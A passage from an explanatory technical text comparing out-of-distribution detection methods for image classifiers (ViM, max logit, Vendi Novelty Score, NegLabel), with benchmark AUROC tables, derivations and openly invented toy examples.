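The results on near-novel classes are consistent with this limit. Mondal and colleagues compared ViM with the max logit score on standard benchmarks. The table gives AUROCs for the near-novel test sets, which are NINCO and SSB-hard in the two ImageNet rows.

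| Known data | Network | ViM | Max logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.887 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.750 | 0.811 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | ResNet-18 | 0.787 | 0.829 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | ResNet-50 | 0.721 | 0.765 |

ViM was ahead only with CIFAR-10, which has the fewest known classes. On more distant images, such as textures and plants, it scored 0.927 with the full ImageNet network, against 0.896 for the max logit. One explanation is that distant images activate directions that are mostly inactive for known images, while images similar to the known classes activate the same directions as known images. More known classes would also leave fewer inactive directions.

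Li and colleagues also found that ViM did not consistently beat max softmax or the Mahalanobis score across networks. A simpler combination, which adds the normalised max softmax and Mahalanobis scores, helped some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining a logit score with a score based on all the features therefore adds little when the features of known and novel images overlap.

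### How much an image adds to diversity

Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the idea that a novel image should make a collection more varied. They measure variety with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different items in the collection. Ten identical images score 1, and ten images whose feature vectors are all at right angles to one another score 10.

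They first scale every feature vector to length 1, giving $h$. For each class $c$ with $N_c$ training images, they compute the matrix $\rho_c$ and the version of the Vendi score they use for classes:

$$\rho_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_i h_i h_i^\top, \qquad \text{VS}_2 = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Tr}(\rho_c^2)}$$

The novelty of an image for that class, $\Delta_c$, is the increase in the logarithm of this score when the image joins the class. For a large class, the formula reduces to

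$$N_c\,\Delta_c(x) \approx 2\left(1-\frac{s_c(x)}{\bar s_c}\right)$$

where $s_c(x)$ is the average squared cosine between the new image's features and those of the class's training images, and $\bar s_c$ is the same average over pairs of training images. So the increase in diversity is large when the image resembles the class less than its members resemble one another. Despite the method's name, this is a familiarity score turned upside down, which is also a possible reading of the unknown-entity features in language models.

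Pasarkar and Dieng simplify the calculation by keeping only the main direction $u_c$ of each class, with its eigenvalue $\lambda_c$:

$$N_c\,\Delta_c(x) \approx 2-\frac{2\,(u_c\cdot h)^2}{\lambda_c}$$

Keeping only one direction per class loses very little, because the largest eigenvalue of a class is on average about ten times the next one. Using 50 directions per class instead changed the average AUROC by at most 0.001. The method also worked as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them, so it needs only a rough description of each class.

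The table compares the three measures on the toy network with a handle feature. It assumes that all training images of dogs point in the same direction, so $\lambda_c = 1$.

| Image | Fur, wheel, wing, handle | Max logit | Length of residual | Vendi term for dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dog | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint dog | (1.5, 0, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog in a harness with a handle | (3, 0, 0, 3) | 6 | 3 | 1 |
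| Dog in a car | (3, 3, 0, 0) | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Teapot with a strong handle response | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 5) | 0.3 | 5 | 1.98 |
| Creature with a dog's parts rearranged | (3, 0, 0, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The Vendi term rises for the harness indirectly, because every feature vector has length 1 and a strong handle response leaves a smaller share for fur. A wheel has the same effect, so the term cannot distinguish something new from something familiar in an unexpected place. Only the residual separates the harness from the car. The Vendi term also does not respond to a general weakening of the features, which the max logit detects.

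The full method adds up the terms for the classes with the highest probabilities, weighting each by $p_c^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.01 still gets a weight of 0.63, so an image can get a high score when its probability is spread over many classes. The score therefore partly measures uncertainty about the label. Replacing the weighted sum with the lowest single-class term reduced the average AUROC from 0.893 to 0.850 for a ResNet-50, but by only 0.002 for a vision transformer. An optional last step subtracts a similar novelty term computed on the whole training set.

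Pasarkar and Dieng tested the method on three ImageNet networks. The table shows their averages for the two near-novel datasets. RMDS++ is a variant of Mahalanobis++ that subtracts the distance to the overall average of the training data.

| Novel images | Measure | Max softmax | RMDS++ | Vendi Novelty Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | AUROC | 0.709 | 0.726 | 0.752 |
| SSB-hard | FPR95 | 80.6% | 83.2% | 76.1% |
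| NINCO | AUROC | 0.799 | 0.861 | 0.862 |
| NINCO | FPR95 | 65.1% | 49.8% | 47.1% |

The Vendi Novelty Score was the best of the three on both datasets, but it still accepted three quarters of the SSB-hard images. Its gains were largest on distant images. On iNaturalist, its FPR95 was 12.9%, compared with 41.1% for max softmax. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, its FPR95 was 60.3%, slightly worse than the 58.9% for max softmax.

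The ranking also depends on the network. With the ResNet-50, AdaSCALE reached an AUROC of 0.817 on SSB-hard, compared with 0.738 for the Vendi Novelty Score. AdaSCALE rescales each image's activations and then applies a score based on the logits, so in this case a measure of familiar evidence was clearly better than a measure of added diversity.

### Words for things outside the known classes

All the methods that use $z$ are limited by what a classifier learned from its known classes. Vision-language models such as CLIP can compare a photograph with words for things that are not on the list. NegLabel, a 2024 method, collects a large number of such words from a dictionary-like database. It keeps those that are least similar in meaning to the known labels, and computes

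$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{k\in\text{known}} e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{k\in\text{known}} e^{s_k/\tau}+\sum_{m\in\text{outside}} e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

Here $s$ is the similarity between the image and a word, and $\tau$ is a small constant that exaggerates differences. A low score means the outside words match better, so the detector flags the image.

The table gives invented similarities for a detector with the known labels "dog", "car" and "plane". For simplicity, the calculation uses only the best match on each side and sets $\tau$ to 0.01.

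| Photograph | Best known label | Best outside word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teapot | dog, 0.18 | teapot, 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Hoverboard | car, 0.19 | skateboard, 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Wolf, with "wolf" not in the vocabulary | dog, 0.24 | teapot, 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Wolf, with "wolf" in the vocabulary | dog, 0.24 | wolf, 0.29 | 0.01 |
| Creature with a dog's parts rearranged | dog, 0.25 | teapot, 0.15 | 1.00 |

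This method gives the clearest positive sign of novelty of those discussed here. It flags the teapot for looking like a teapot, and would give it a low score even if it also had some fur. It can also find objects that have no word of their own, such as the hoverboard, as long as they resemble an outside word more than a known label.

The method can find a positive sign of novelty in a teapot only because the model has already learned about teapots from captions. Teapots are simply missing from the list of known classes, so the method recognises a wider set of classes and labels some of them novel. Benchmarks built from ImageNet classes therefore favour it, as they favour networks with broad pretraining. A newly discovered species would be a fairer test.

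Choosing words far from the known labels helps avoid flagging known objects as novel, because a word such as "puppy" would match many ordinary dogs. But it also tends to remove the words needed to detect near relatives of the known classes, such as "wolf". The method is then weakest on the same novel classes that the max logit misses. Adding these words back would help only with relatives that somebody thought to name, and an "other" class has the same weakness.

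Words for things outside the known classes work better than a single score for the whole image only if the novel object is prominent. An image of a teapot beside a dog matches both "dog" and "teapot". Ge and colleagues got much better results with a similar comparison when they applied it to one box in the image at a time.

For the rearranged creature, the vocabulary would need a word that describes the arrangement, and the nearest ordinary word is still "dog". None of the studies discussed here tests these methods on such an image either. A suitable experiment would move the parts of known objects with an image editor, hide the seams, and compare the scores with those of photographs edited in the same way but with the parts left in place.
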